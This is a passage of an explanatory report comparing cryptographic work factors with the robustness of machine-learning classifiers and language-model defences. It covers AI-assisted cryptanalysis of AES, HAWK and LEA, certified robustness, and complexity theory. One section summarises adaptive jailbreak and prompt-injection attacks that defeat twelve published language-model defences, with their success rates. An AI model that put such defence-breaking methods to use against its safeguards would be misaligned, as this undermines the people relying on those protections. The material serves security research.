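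The two tests also define a break differently. Suppose a jailbreak works on 75 percent of questions, FAR.AI's minimum for calling it universal, and its success on each question is independent of the others. It would work on all eight of Anthropic's questions about one time in ten, and on at least six of them about two times in three. An attack could therefore count as universal in FAR.AI's test and as a failure in Anthropic's.

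Ratios within one study are more reliable, because most of what the unit leaves out is the same for both models. FAR.AI found a difference of at least 7 bits between the weakest and strongest models in the same month, and the UK AI Security Institute found a difference of about 5 bits between two models released half a year apart. Both results suggest that an attacker's choice of model can change the work by a factor of 40 or more. Comparing absolute figures across studies would require a way to convert between expert time and FAR.AI's prices, and none of these studies timed experts on a model that FAR.AI had priced.

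## How reliable is the cost of the best-known attack?

FAR.AI's prices and Anthropic's hours describe attacks that somebody carried out. A successful attack proves only that the work factor is no higher than the money or time that attack took. The true figure could be much lower, because somebody may later publish an attack that takes less. A failed attack proves even less, since a different one might succeed immediately. The cost of the best-known attack is therefore an upper bound on the work factor as of a given date. Later attacks can only lower it, and it rises only if someone finds a mistake in the calculation.

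The security level of a cipher is an upper bound of the same kind, and AES's security level has hardly changed in 25 years.

### Small losses for AES

For about a decade, nobody could break more than seven of AES-128's ten rounds faster than by trying every key. Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger (2011), in *Biclique Cryptanalysis of the Full AES*, then broke all ten with the attack mentioned earlier, which takes about 2¹²⁶·¹ operations. AES remained in use. The attack still covers every possible key, but it sorts the keys into groups that share much of the calculation, so testing another key in a group means redoing only the part that differs. Across the three key lengths of AES, this was 3 to 5 times faster than exhaustive search. For AES-128, the attacker also needs the key's owner to decrypt 2⁸⁸ blocks that the attacker chooses.

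Cryptographers also attack versions of a cipher with fewer rounds to see how much margin the full version has. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best attacks on AES-128 take about 2¹⁶ operations for five rounds and 2⁴⁰ for six, and that the best attack on seven rounds took about 2⁹⁹ until this year.

The seven-round figure fell in July 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the language model Claude Mythos Preview sped up the attack by 200 to 800 times, or 7.6 to 9.6 bits. The older attack guesses one of 256 possible values and looks up each guess in a huge table. The model found a way to cover all 256 guesses with one lookup. Each lookup then required more computation, but the model offset some of this with other savings.

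*An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) reports a new attack that takes between 2⁸⁹·³ and 2⁹¹·⁴ operations and succeeds about 63 percent of the time. On the supercomputer from the start of this report, which does 10¹⁸ operations a second, this would cut the computation from about 20,000 years to between 24 and 104 years. But the attacker still needs 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages encrypted under one key, and the same machine would take 1.3 million years to encrypt them. If those encryptions count as work, the improvement saves less than 2 percent of the total. AES in real use has ten rounds, so the attack didn't require any changes to it.

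The number of operations needed for the seven-round attack has also fallen unevenly. It was 2¹¹⁶ in a 2010 version and 2⁹⁹ in a 2013 version. The figure then stayed the same for 13 years, until a model took about a week to find an idea that removed another 8 to 10 bits. Extrapolating from either the first three years or the next 13 would have given a wrong prediction.

Nobody can run the full attack, so the work it requires can only be estimated. The researchers ran it from start to finish on a toy cipher with a 24-bit key. On full-size seven-round AES, they recovered 50 out of 50 planted keys but skipped the two parts that are too large to run. Anthropic says two of its researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct. Upper bounds for classifiers are more reliable in this one respect, because those attacks are small enough to run in full.

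### A large loss for HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. It had survived two rounds of expert review in a NIST competition when the same Claude model found a symmetry in its lattice that nobody had used. The search took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

For HAWK-256, a small version used as a target for attackers, the number of operations needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the released code takes about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. At the same speed, 2⁶⁴ operations would have taken that server about 28,000 years.

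The larger versions of HAWK remain impractical to attack. Anthropic describes the effect as cutting the key size in half, because HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its old strength, but this doesn't mean that it has half as many bits of security. The cryptographer Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, puts HAWK-512 at no more than 108 bits, down from a target of 128, and gives 81 as a speculative figure.

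| Target | Earlier bound | New bound | Bits lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128, all ten rounds (2011) | 2¹²⁸ | 2¹²⁶·¹ | 1.9 |
| AES-128, seven rounds (2026) | 2⁹⁹ | 2⁸⁹·³ to 2⁹¹·⁴ | 7.6 to 9.7 |
| HAWK-256 (2026) | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ | 26 |
| HAWK-512 (2026) | 2¹²⁸ | at most 2¹⁰⁸, perhaps 2⁸¹ | 20 to 47 |

No product used HAWK, so no user lost any protection. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* page now lists the scheme as withdrawn by its designers. One of them, Léo Ducas, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that HAWK can still be used securely, but not efficiently enough to compete. He adds that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and that a person working on the problem reached similar results later the same week. The bound would probably have fallen soon even without AI.

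Other schemes have lost far more security. SIKE reached the fourth round of an earlier NIST competition before researchers broke it in an hour on a laptop. Its smallest version was supposed to be as hard to break as AES-128. A laptop runs about 2⁴³ processor cycles in an hour, so the loss was at least 85 bits. Claude Mythos Preview also attacked 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for low-power devices. The best published attack took 2⁸⁶ operations and 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages, while the new one takes under an hour on a desktop computer and fewer than 2³⁰ messages. The work fell by about 40 bits, compared with fewer than ten for seven-round AES. Anthropic is still working out the details, but a likely reason for the difference is that far fewer people had tried to break LEA.

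### The record for machine-learning defences

Published defences for machine-learning models have usually failed as soon as skilled attackers tested them. In 2020, Carlini and his colleagues broke the 13 image-classifier defences mentioned earlier, although most of the designers had seriously tried to attack their own work. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) had similar success against 12 defences for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Some of these defences target jailbreaks, and others target prompt injection, in which text from a third party, such as an email, hijacks a model that is working for somebody else.

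The team used adaptive attacks, meaning they tailored each attack to the defence it targeted. Attack success rates against most of the 12 defences were originally reported as near zero.

| Type of defence | Defences | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | over 95%, over 95%, 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100%, 96% |
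| A separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | over 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
| A check that the attacker doesn't know about | MELON, Data Sentinel | 95%, over 80% |

The attack on MELON succeeded 95 percent of the time when the attacker knew how the defence worked, and 76 percent of the time without that knowledge, so secrecy added very little protection.

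These falls look modest in bits. The success rate of attacks on MetaSecAlign rose from 2 percent to 96 percent, a factor of 48, or 5.6 bits. A 2 percent success rate corresponds to only 5.6 bits to begin with, so MetaSecAlign had almost none left. Seven-round AES lost more than 5.6 bits in July but still had about 90 left.

Even the 5.6 bits make the comparison look better than it is, because they leave out the work of the attacks. An adaptive attack tries many prompts on each target, and Nasr and colleagues did not set out to count them. They used plenty of computation to test whether the defences could be broken at all. They also argued that a defence should not get credit for taking a moderate amount of computation to break, and gave the example of one that falls to a cluster of GPUs running for 24 hours. With 100 chips at 10¹⁵ FLOPs a second, such an attack would take about 2⁷³ FLOPs,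 as much as 2³¹ ordinary answers from an 8B model. That is trivial by cryptographic standards, but far more than any of the jailbreaks measured earlier in this report, the most demanding of which took about 13 bits by the same measure.

### What a weak test measures

Suppose a designer runs a set of old jailbreaks against a new defence and they succeed on 2 of 100 requests. Those successes put an upper bound on the work factor for the two requests. The other 98 have no upper bound, because no attack has succeeded on them, and no lower bound, because a different attack might work on the first try.

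Retries aren't independent here, so the 2 percent success rate doesn't mean that the attack takes 50 attempts on average, or 5.6 bits. A fixed prompt that has failed usually fails again, and an attacker who changes the prompt is no longer running the attack the designer measured.

The designers of AES built it to withstand differential and linear cryptanalysis, the leading methods of the 1990s. Testing AES with only the standard forms of those two methods would produce no successes, but no cryptographer would call that evidence for 128 bits of security, because the designers had already chosen the cipher to pass. Many designers of language model defences run the same kind of test, training or tuning the defences on public collections of attacks and then evaluating them on similar ones. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero success rates on public benchmarks were often among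 the easiest to break.

### Defences that have lasted

Strict adversarial training has a much better record. It searches for new attacks against the network throughout training instead of relying on a fixed set made in advance. Nasr and colleagues describe it as the only kind of adversarial training that has given meaningful robustness.

The *MemLoss* results discussed earlier support this. Switching from a standard gradient attack to AutoAttack raised the attacker's success rate against one hardened network only from 47.0 to 50.2 percent, a loss of 0.1 bits. That is far less than MetaSecAlign's loss of 5.6 bits, so a reader can give the original measurement some weight.

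The lasting result of adversarial training, though, is a limit on how many pictures an attacker can break within one perturbation budget, and those pictures still take little work to break. So adversarial training is good evidence that a robustness figure can hold up for years, but the figure doesn't represent a large work factor.

### AI systems as cryptanalysts

The record of attacks so far mostly reflects how much time human experts had. *CryptanalysisBench* measures how much of their work language models can now do. Most of its 191 tasks use schemes that lost in NIST competitions. In each task, a model gets the scheme's source code and must write a program that wins a security game against freshly drawn secrets. In yes-or-no games, the program must win at least 17 of 20 rounds, which would happen by random guessing about once in 800 tries.

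Fluri and colleagues tested five models available in July 2026. In the table below, the "known breaks" row covers 49 schemes that already had a published practical attack. The other rows cover 142 schemes with almost no such attacks, first in three weakened versions and then at full strength.

| Schemes broken | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
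| Known breaks | 85.7% | 75.5% | 75.5% | 73.5% | 65.3% |
| Easy version | 35.7% | 19.3% | 17.1% | 22.1% | 14.3% |
| Medium version | 23.6% | 11.4% | 8.6% | 13.6% | 9.3% |
| Hard version | 16.9% | 8.5% | 7.7% | 7.0% | 8.5% |
| Full strength | 8.9% | 7.4% | 6.7% | 5.9% | 4.4% |

The lower rows overstate how much cryptanalysis the models did. The models broke 14 schemes at full strength, but ten of the breaks exploited programming errors in the sample code, two exploited gaps in the written specification, and only two exploited a flaw in the design. Some breaks of weakened versions relied on mistakes made while weakening the scheme.

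Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 independently found a design flaw in SpoC, a candidate with a 128-bit key in a competition that began in 2019. The flaw lets an attacker recover the key with two queries and very little computation. Earlier public attacks had worked only on reduced or smaller versions. The other design flaw was in KINDI, a key-exchange scheme. Its designers had left out a standard safety check to save time, because they had a proof that the check was unnecessary. Claude Mythos 5 exploited an error in that proof to recover the secret key.

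Other companies have since reported similar work. TechNode's *MiniMax publishes AI-discovered cryptographic attacks with papers and code* (2026) reports that one of MiniMax's internal models helped find attacks on experimental schemes, which the company has published. This week Meta described an AI-assisted statistical test that reaches four rounds of a weakened version of the cipher AEGIS-128L, twice as many as before. EconoTimes' *Meta AI research extends tests of weakened AEGIS-128L cipher* (2026) reports that the test uses 65,536 encryptions and finds no weakness in the full cipher.

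### How long will a stated level hold?

Aumasson expects that language models won't break the established ciphers and hash functions. Designers of these schemes try to remove every pattern that would allow a simpler description of the computation, which leaves little for a clever idea to exploit. Most attacks on them are variations on one method, which people have explored for decades. He thinks the more significant result may be that Claude Mythos Preview looked for a better attack on AES and found nothing beyond seven rounds.

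His argument covers ciphers without mathematical structure. Public-key schemes need such structure to work, and the attack on HAWK and November's lattice attack both exploited it. Classifiers are probably even more vulnerable, because developers train them by following gradients, and an attacker with white-box access can follow the same gradients.

Models already do much of the attacking here too. Two of the main attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* use a language model to propose new prompts and learn from the results. On a subset of the defences, the automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the more than 500 entrants in a competition collectively succeeded every time. For image classifiers, *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether a model can write attack code for a published defence without help. Its premise is that such defences are generally much easier to break than traditional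 security systems.

If a search that takes $100,000 and 60 hours can lower the security level of a scheme by 20 bits or more after experts had reviewed it for two years, the figure for a defence that only its own designers have attacked is unlikely to last long. A developer can at least pay for such a search before publishing. If the defence withstands it, its figure is better supported than that of a defence tested only against last year's jailbreaks, even if the reported success rates are the same.

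### What to state with the number

A work factor needs a date, the name of the attack that sets the bound, the unit, and the break event. The date is needed because an attack that takes less work may appear later. The table gives all four for HAWK-256 and for one of the language models from *Risk Under Pressure*.

| | HAWK-256 | Tulu 3 after preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 28 July 2026 | 2026 |
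| Attack | Anthropic's key-recovery attack | Ready-made templates |
| Break event | Recovering the secret key | A forbidden answer, for at least half of 200 requests |
| Unit | Operations of about 14,000 processor cycles, judging by the running time | FLOPs per request |
| Work factor | 2³⁸ | 2⁴⁵·² |

The 2³⁸ operations for HAWK-256 kept a 96-core server busy for nearly four hours, whereas a single data-centre chip at full speed could do the 2⁴⁵·² FLOPs for the language model in about 0.04 seconds. Without the units, the language model would seem over a hundred times harder to break than HAWK-256.

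## Can a minimum cost of attacking a classifier be proved?

All the work factors measured so far are upper bounds, which a better attack could lower. Proving a lower bound means showing that no attack, including those nobody has thought of, takes less than a stated amount of work. Cryptographers have such proofs for a few schemes and rely on assumptions for the rest. Several theorems about classifiers look like lower bounds, but they rule out very different things.

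### What cryptographers can prove

The one-time pad is the best-known encryption scheme with an unconditional proof of security. The sender shifts each letter of the message along the alphabet by a random amount, and the list of shifts is the key. An eavesdropper who tries every key gets every possible message of that length. For example, the same four scrambled letters become SELL under one key and HOLD under another, and the eavesdropper can't tell which is right. Shannon proved that even unlimited computing power doesn't help. However, the key has to be as long as the message, and the sender can never reuse it.

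AES encrypts gigabytes under a 128-bit key. Usually only one key decrypts that much data into something sensible, so AES is secure only if finding that key takes too long. Nobody has proved that it does. *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster* (benwr, 2026) explains that cryptographers have basically no problems they can prove are easy to pose and hard to solve, only problems they suspect are hard. A reduction ties a scheme's security to one of these problems, sometimes losing bits of security, but the scheme still depends on the unproved assumption that the problem is hard.

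Proofs of a minimum attack cost are scarce because proving that some family of ciphers resists every efficient attacker would also prove that P and NP differ. P is the class of problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check quickly. Finding a cipher's key is in NP, so if the two classes were the same, attackers could recover such keys efficiently. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (3 December 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics and advised readers not to expect AI to settle it soon.

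### Certificates

Like the proof for the one-time pad, a certificate for a classifier shows that the attacker has nothing to find. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) defines a certificate as a distance within which no change to the input can change the prediction. The prediction may still be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that a classifier both gets right and can certify at a given distance.

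Randomized smoothing turns any classifier into one with certificates. It makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and outputs the class with the most votes. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ the top class's share of the votes and p₂ the runner-up's share. The certified L2 distance is

R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) credits Cohen and colleagues with this result and describes it as the strongest known for L2 distance.

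Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, and "cat" gets 99 percent of the votes. Then Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, and R is 1.16. The method works because a small change to the picture barely changes the distribution of its noisy copies. An attacker who changes the picture by a distance of 0.5 can push the vote for "cat" no lower than 91 percent. At a distance of 1 the vote can fall to 63 percent, and at 1.16 to 50 percent, where another class could win. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, a distance of 1.16 changes each value by about 5 levels out of 255.

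The defender has to estimate the vote shares by sampling. If 100,000 noisy copies of a picture all get the same label, the defender can be 99.9 percent confident that the label's true share is at least 99.993 percent, which gives a certified distance of 1.91. A sample of this size can't certify a larger distance with this noise, and ten times as many copies would raise the limit only to 2.17. So the defender runs the network about 2¹⁷ times for each picture, and the certificate still has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, which a cryptographer would call 10 bits of statistical security.

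Lipschitz networks need only one run, and their certificates are certain. A network's Lipschitz constant L is the most its output scores can change per unit of change in the input. If the winning score leads by m, the certified L2 distance is m / (√2 × L), so a lead of 0.5 with L = 1 certifies a distance of 0.35. The simple way to bound L for an ordinary network is to multiply the constants of its layers. Ten layers that can each double a change give a bound of 1,024, which shrinks the certified distance to 0.0003. Designers of Lipschitz networks therefore build every layer so that it can't enlarge a change. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) point out in *LipNeXt* that attention, the type of layer most language models rely on, has no straightforward bound of this kind.

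### The minimum that a certificate proves

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares smoothing methods by L1 distance, the sum of the sizes of all the changes. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results of the best earlier method in that comparison, from 2020. The last column converts each accuracy into the minimum average number of pictures an attacker has to try, in bits.

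| Certified L1 distance | Total change allowed | Certified accuracy | Proven minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 128 levels | 69.8% | 1.7 bits |
| 1.0 | 255 levels | 59.4% | 1.3 bits |
| 2.0 | 510 levels | 43.7% | 0.8 bits |
| 3.0 | 765 levels | 29.2% | 0.5 bits |

At a distance of 0.5, at most 30.2 percent of the pictures can fail. An attacker who draws pictures at random therefore needs at least 3.3 of them on average, however much computation is available for each. This lower bound assumes that the test set represents the pictures the attacker will draw, but it doesn't rely on any unproven assumption about hard problems. The bound is tiny, and proving 128 bits this way would require a network that is right, and certified, on all but one picture in 2¹²⁸. If the attacker has to change the prediction on one particular certified picture, the work factor is infinite.

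The paper reports 76.1 percent for its own method at a distance of 3.0. But the method calculates the effect of the noise on a linear approximation of the network, so the figure is only as good as the approximation. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, an older method certifies 42.8 percent at a distance of 0.5 and 10.4 percent at 3.0. At an L2 distance of 1, Hu and colleagues report up to 8 percent more certified accuracy on ImageNet than earlier Lipschitz networks. Their networks have one to two billion parameters and were still improving with size, whereas most earlier designs had at most 32 million and soon stopped improving.

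Larger networks may increase these distances, but the distances are still short. The one in the last row of the table allows a quarter of the total change in the 3,060-level budget that Scionis and colleagues used. A line drawn across a handwritten digit, as in the test by Gilmer and colleagues, changes the image by far more than most certified distances, but a person can still read the digit.

### A classifier that checks signatures

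Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) made the same complaint about certificates in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*. They showed that, for a specially constructed task, a classifier can instead rely on the attacker's limited computing power, as a cipher does.

The construction starts with any classifier that small changes can fool. For each picture, the data supplier creates a fresh pair of keys, signs the picture with the private key and keeps that key secret. The supplier then attaches the signature and the public key to the picture. An error-correcting code keeps the public key readable even if an attacker alters many of its bits. The new classifier first checks the signature. If the signature is valid, the old classifier labels the picture. If not, the new classifier reports tampering and the attack fails.

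An attacker who may alter only a limited number of bits has few options:

- Altering only the signature doesn't help, because the picture and its label stay the same.
- Altering the picture requires a valid signature for the new version, which the attacker would have to forge.
- Substituting a new public key takes more alterations than the budget allows, because of the error-correcting code.

Suppose the attacker may alter 1,000 bits and could fool the old classifier on some picture by altering 100. The signatures have 512 bits and 128-bit security, and the code can repair up to 1,000 wrong bits in the public key. An attacker with unlimited computing power alters the 100 bits, finds a valid signature by exhaustive search and replaces the old one, which takes at most 612 alterations in total. Any other attacker needs about 2¹²⁸ operations to forge the signature. The proof shows that if an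 attack raises the classifier's error rate above its ordinary level by some margin, the same attack forges signatures with probability at least equal to that margin, in about the same time.

So this classifier has a security level in the same sense as a signature scheme. But it still makes ordinary errors, and an attacker who does not care which picture is misclassified can wait for one without attacking a signature. The 128-bit level applies only to pictures that the classifier already gets right.

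They also depend on the signature scheme, whose security level is based on the best attack known. According to *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026), unpublished findings at OpenAI and Anthropic recently prompted the US National Security Agency to urge an immediate move to post-quantum schemes.

The construction requires somebody to sign every input before the attacker can alter it, and few inputs arrive signed. A camera could sign its photographs, but it would also sign a photograph of an altered stop sign. Anyone can also create a new pair of keys and sign any picture. The budget rules this out by requiring the attacker to stay close to an input that somebody else supplied, but a person who writes a jailbreak prompt has no such original.

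Prompt injection fits somewhat better, since software can verify which instructions came from the user and which text came from an email. But the model still has to read the email to do its task, and a signature check can't stop the email from influencing the model's output.

Garg and colleagues also give a version for classifiers that must always output a label, such as one that reads traffic signs and can't report tampering instead. Each input contains many copies of a string, and the label is 1 if the string is a valid signature and 0 if it is random. The classifier answers 1 if any copy is valid. An attacker would have to spoil every copy to turn a 1 into a 0, which exceeds the attacker's budget, and would have to forge a signature to turn a 0 into a 1. Because the label depends on the signature, this version can't protect an existing task such as recognising cats.

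The paper acknowledges that someone might dismiss all this as ad hoc, but notes that nobody had previously proved that computationally hard problems could help a classifier at all. It leaves open whether anything similar is possible for natural tasks such as image classification.

### Proving a gap would prove that P and NP differ

Garg and colleagues also proved a converse. Suppose that 60 percent of pictures have an adversarial example within the budget, but no efficient attacker finds one for more than 5 percent. Any substantial gap of this kind produces problems in NP that are hard on average, provided that a computer can efficiently generate pictures, train the classifier and check distances.

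The proof turns each picture into a logical formula that has a solution exactly when an adversarial example exists. In this example, 60 percent of the formulas have solutions, and efficient attackers solve at most 5 percent. The proof then groups many formulas together and requires solutions to about a third of each group. Nearly every group has enough solvable formulas to meet this requirement, but efficient attackers fail on a noticeable share of groups. Combining many groups makes an efficient attacker's chance of success negligible.

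If P and NP were equal, an efficient attacker could solve all these puzzles, and no gap could exist. An unconditional proof that a family of classifiers has such a gap would therefore also prove that P and NP differ. Certificates avoid this obstacle because they show that no adversarial example exists.

The theorem concerns infinite families of classifiers, so a proof that fooling one particular network takes at least 2⁶⁰ operations wouldn't settle P versus NP. The proof would still have to show that no shortcut exists for a specific computation, which cryptographers don't know how to do for AES. It would also have to exclude the program discussed earlier that prints an adversarial example.

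### When the defender has the hard problem

Computational hardness can also limit the defender. Bubeck and colleagues, and separately Degwekar and Vaikuntanathan, constructed tasks for which a robust classifier exists but, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient training method can find it. In one of these tasks, learning a classifier that is right 99 percent of the time under attack is as hard as Learning Parity with Noise, the problem of recovering a secret string of bits from many equations, some of them wrong, that each give whether a selection of the bits adds up to an odd or even number.

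These results suggest why a defender might fail to train a robust network even where one exists, but they don't set a minimum on the attacker's work. Garg and colleagues combined them with their signature check to construct a task for which every efficiently trained classifier is vulnerable to attackers with unlimited computing power, but one classifier resists all efficient attackers.

Ball and colleagues proved a related theorem in 2025. Under cryptographic assumptions, they showed that for some language models, no filter can reliably tell harmful prompts from harmless ones if it uses much less computation than the model.

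### Worst-case complexity

The constructions above use artificial tasks. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, studied a much wider class of classifiers, ReLU networks, which use only addition, multiplication by constants and a step that replaces negative numbers with zero. They proved that deciding whether an adversarial example exists within a given distance of a picture is NP-complete, so if P and NP differ, no efficient method can answer this question for every network and every picture.

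Such networks can compute any logical formula. The proof uses this to turn a formula into a network whose inputs stand for the values of the formula's variables. An adversarial example exists exactly when some choice of values makes the formula true, so anyone who could always find adversarial examples could also solve the formulas.

Training a robust classifier is even harder, because the defender has to find weights for which every permitted alteration fails, while an attacker needs only one altered input that works. Checking even one set of weights means solving the attacker's problem. Marro and Lombardi proved that finding such weights is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, even if the network has to resist attacks on only one picture. Computer scientists believe that Σ₂ᴾ-complete problems would remain hard even with a machine that solved any NP problem instantly. Marro and Lombardi suggest that this is one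 reason attackers have broken so many defences.

They also describe a defence in which the defender runs an exact attack on each picture that arrives and raises an alarm if an adversarial example exists within the budget. An attacker who stays within the budget can't succeed, because the original picture is a nearby input with a different label. Finding an attack that exceeds the budget becomes Σ₂ᴾ-hard, but the defender has to solve an NP-hard problem for every input.

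These results don't establish how much work a typical attack takes. NP-hardness concerns the hardest networks and pictures, and the proof obtains them by building networks from formulas. An attacker faces one trained network and can often choose the picture. Fortnow writes in *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that people who don't look for hard problems will rarely encounter one they can't solve.

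In Marro and Lombardi's experiments on small networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, the best result from seven ordinary attacks overestimated the true smallest adversarial change by between 2 and 5 percent on average. Attacking the undefended network in *MemLoss* is the same broad kind of problem, and the attack succeeded on every picture within 200 gradient steps.

Newer theorems show that hard networks aren't isolated cases, since slightly changing their weights at random doesn't make exact verification easy. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) gives one such result, and *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) discusses a similar one, which holds unless randomised algorithms can efficiently solve every problem in NP. But the original network can still be one designed to be hard, and an attacker needs only one adversarial example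 for the network under attack, not an exact check of every network.

### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-hardness doesn't give a minimum number of steps, even for the hardest cases. It rules out only polynomial running times, and only if P and NP differ. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) explains that researchers who wanted a stronger statement usually assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). ETH concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing values for n yes-or-no variables to satisfy a list of conditions. Each condition specifies values for three variables, and at least one of the three must match. Under ETH, there is a constant c above zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.

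In October 2026 two AI models refuted it. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found its core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. OpenAI published its own proof in the same week. A month later, Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, described a simpler one. Fortnow's account in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm. Apart from a polynomial factor, it is 2 to a power proportional to

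n × (log log n) / √(log n)

The fraction shrinks towards zero very slowly as n grows, but the power eventually falls below cn for every c. If the constant factor is 1 and the logarithms are base 2, the power is 0.75n for a formula with 2⁶⁴ variables and 0.5n for one with 2²⁵⁶.

The refutation removes the support for every exponential lower bound that assumed ETH or its stronger version, including some about neural networks. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) used ETH to bound the time needed to verify ReLU networks and to compute their Lipschitz constants. Such bounds may still be true, as Fortnow points out, but they now need another argument.

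The NP-hardness results still hold. Marro and Lombardi's theorems don't assume ETH, and P versus NP is still open. The new algorithm doesn't help with many other problems in NP, because rewriting them as 3-SAT adds too many variables. For example, testing one AES key takes about 33,000 gates, so a formula for finding the 128-bit key has roughly 33,000 variables. Even a hypothetical algorithm that solved n-variable formulas in 2^(n/100) steps would need about 2³³⁰ steps, far more than trying every key.

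The refutation also didn't make any real formula easier to solve. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is just an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. The technique's use in cryptography is also theoretical. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) presents a derivation, written by ChatGPT, that applies it to some lattice problems. The sizes involved are so large that the derivation doesn't establish a point at which the attack would become worthwhile.

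The new algorithm leaves Garg and colleagues' construction mostly intact. To get short signatures, they assumed that some one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, take exponential time to reverse. The algorithm rules this out for the simplest candidates, which need only a fixed number of gates for each bit of input, because reversing such a function is a 3-SAT problem with few extra variables. It doesn't rule this out for functions that need many more gates per bit, for the same reason that it doesn't affect AES.

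The evidence behind such assumptions varies. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a two-year-old draft about why people believed that certain problems were hard. One was 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The best algorithm known at the time took about n² steps for a list of n numbers. People believed that nothing could do substantially better mainly because many had tried and failed, which the draft describes as "not mathematical evidence". That conjecture was also refuted in October. For P and NP, the draft gives an additional reason, which it presents as more convincing: an efficient algorithm for one NP-complete problem would make every problem in NP efficiently solvable. Confidence in a particular cipher or signature scheme has no such support and depends mostly on how hard people have tried to break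 it.

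## Do robustness challenges earn the confidence that cipher competitions do?

Cryptographers organise much of the effort to break new schemes through public competitions. Machine-learning researchers have run similar challenges since 2017, and AI companies now sponsor large contests in which people attack language models for money. Participants find many weaknesses, but few of these contests were designed to measure the least work a successful attack requires.

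### The AES contest

NIST announced in January 1997 that it wanted a new encryption standard, and by August 1998 had accepted 15 candidates. *Status Report on the First Round* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 1999) says that every design had to be public and royalty-free, and had to encrypt 128-bit blocks under keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. NIST judged the specifications and code the teams originally submitted, so everyone attacked the same targets.

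The people best able to attack a candidate cipher had often designed a rival, so they had a reason to break it. Members of the Serpent and Twofish teams, for example, helped break MAGENTA, another candidate. When public comments closed after eight months, five of the 15 candidates had serious weaknesses. In FROG, also a candidate, about one key in 2³⁰ was weak, and attacking a weak key took about 2⁵⁶ operations. Dividing the work by the probability of success gives 2⁸⁶ operations, or 86 bits of security, for a cipher whose shortest keys have 128 bits.

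Some candidates had drawn no comments on their security, so the absence of an attack on them meant little. NIST's reviewers agreed that they couldn't pick finalists by a purely quantitative method. They removed the weakest designs first, then weighed speed, simplicity and security margin. If analysts think a cipher needs 10 rounds to be secure and it has 12, its margin is 20 percent. The best attack on AES-128 that saves more than two bits reaches seven of its ten rounds, so the cipher's margin over the attacked rounds is currently 43 percent.

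NIST chose Rijndael, the cipher now called AES, on 2 October 2000, according to its *AES Development* page. The candidates had been public for just over two years. Cryptographers in NESSIE, a European research project, thought the finalists had received very little analysis compared with the 17 person-years that IBM had spent on the previous standard. Much of today's confidence in AES has built up in the 26 years since the contest ended.

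### How often do the survivors fail?

In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, Bernstein (2023) followed the 69 schemes that entered NIST's post-quantum competition in 2017. He counted a scheme as broken if its smallest version was known to be easier to break than AES-128.

| Group | Schemes | Broken by November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All entries | 69 | 33 (48%) |
| Unbroken after the first round | 48 | 12 (25%) |
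| Of those, chosen by NIST for the second round | 28 | 10 (36%) |
| Of those, not chosen | 20 | 2 (10%) |

A scheme that survived a round of expert attack therefore had about a one in four chance of being broken within the next five years. The true failure rates could be higher, since unbroken schemes may be vulnerable to attacks no one has thought of yet.

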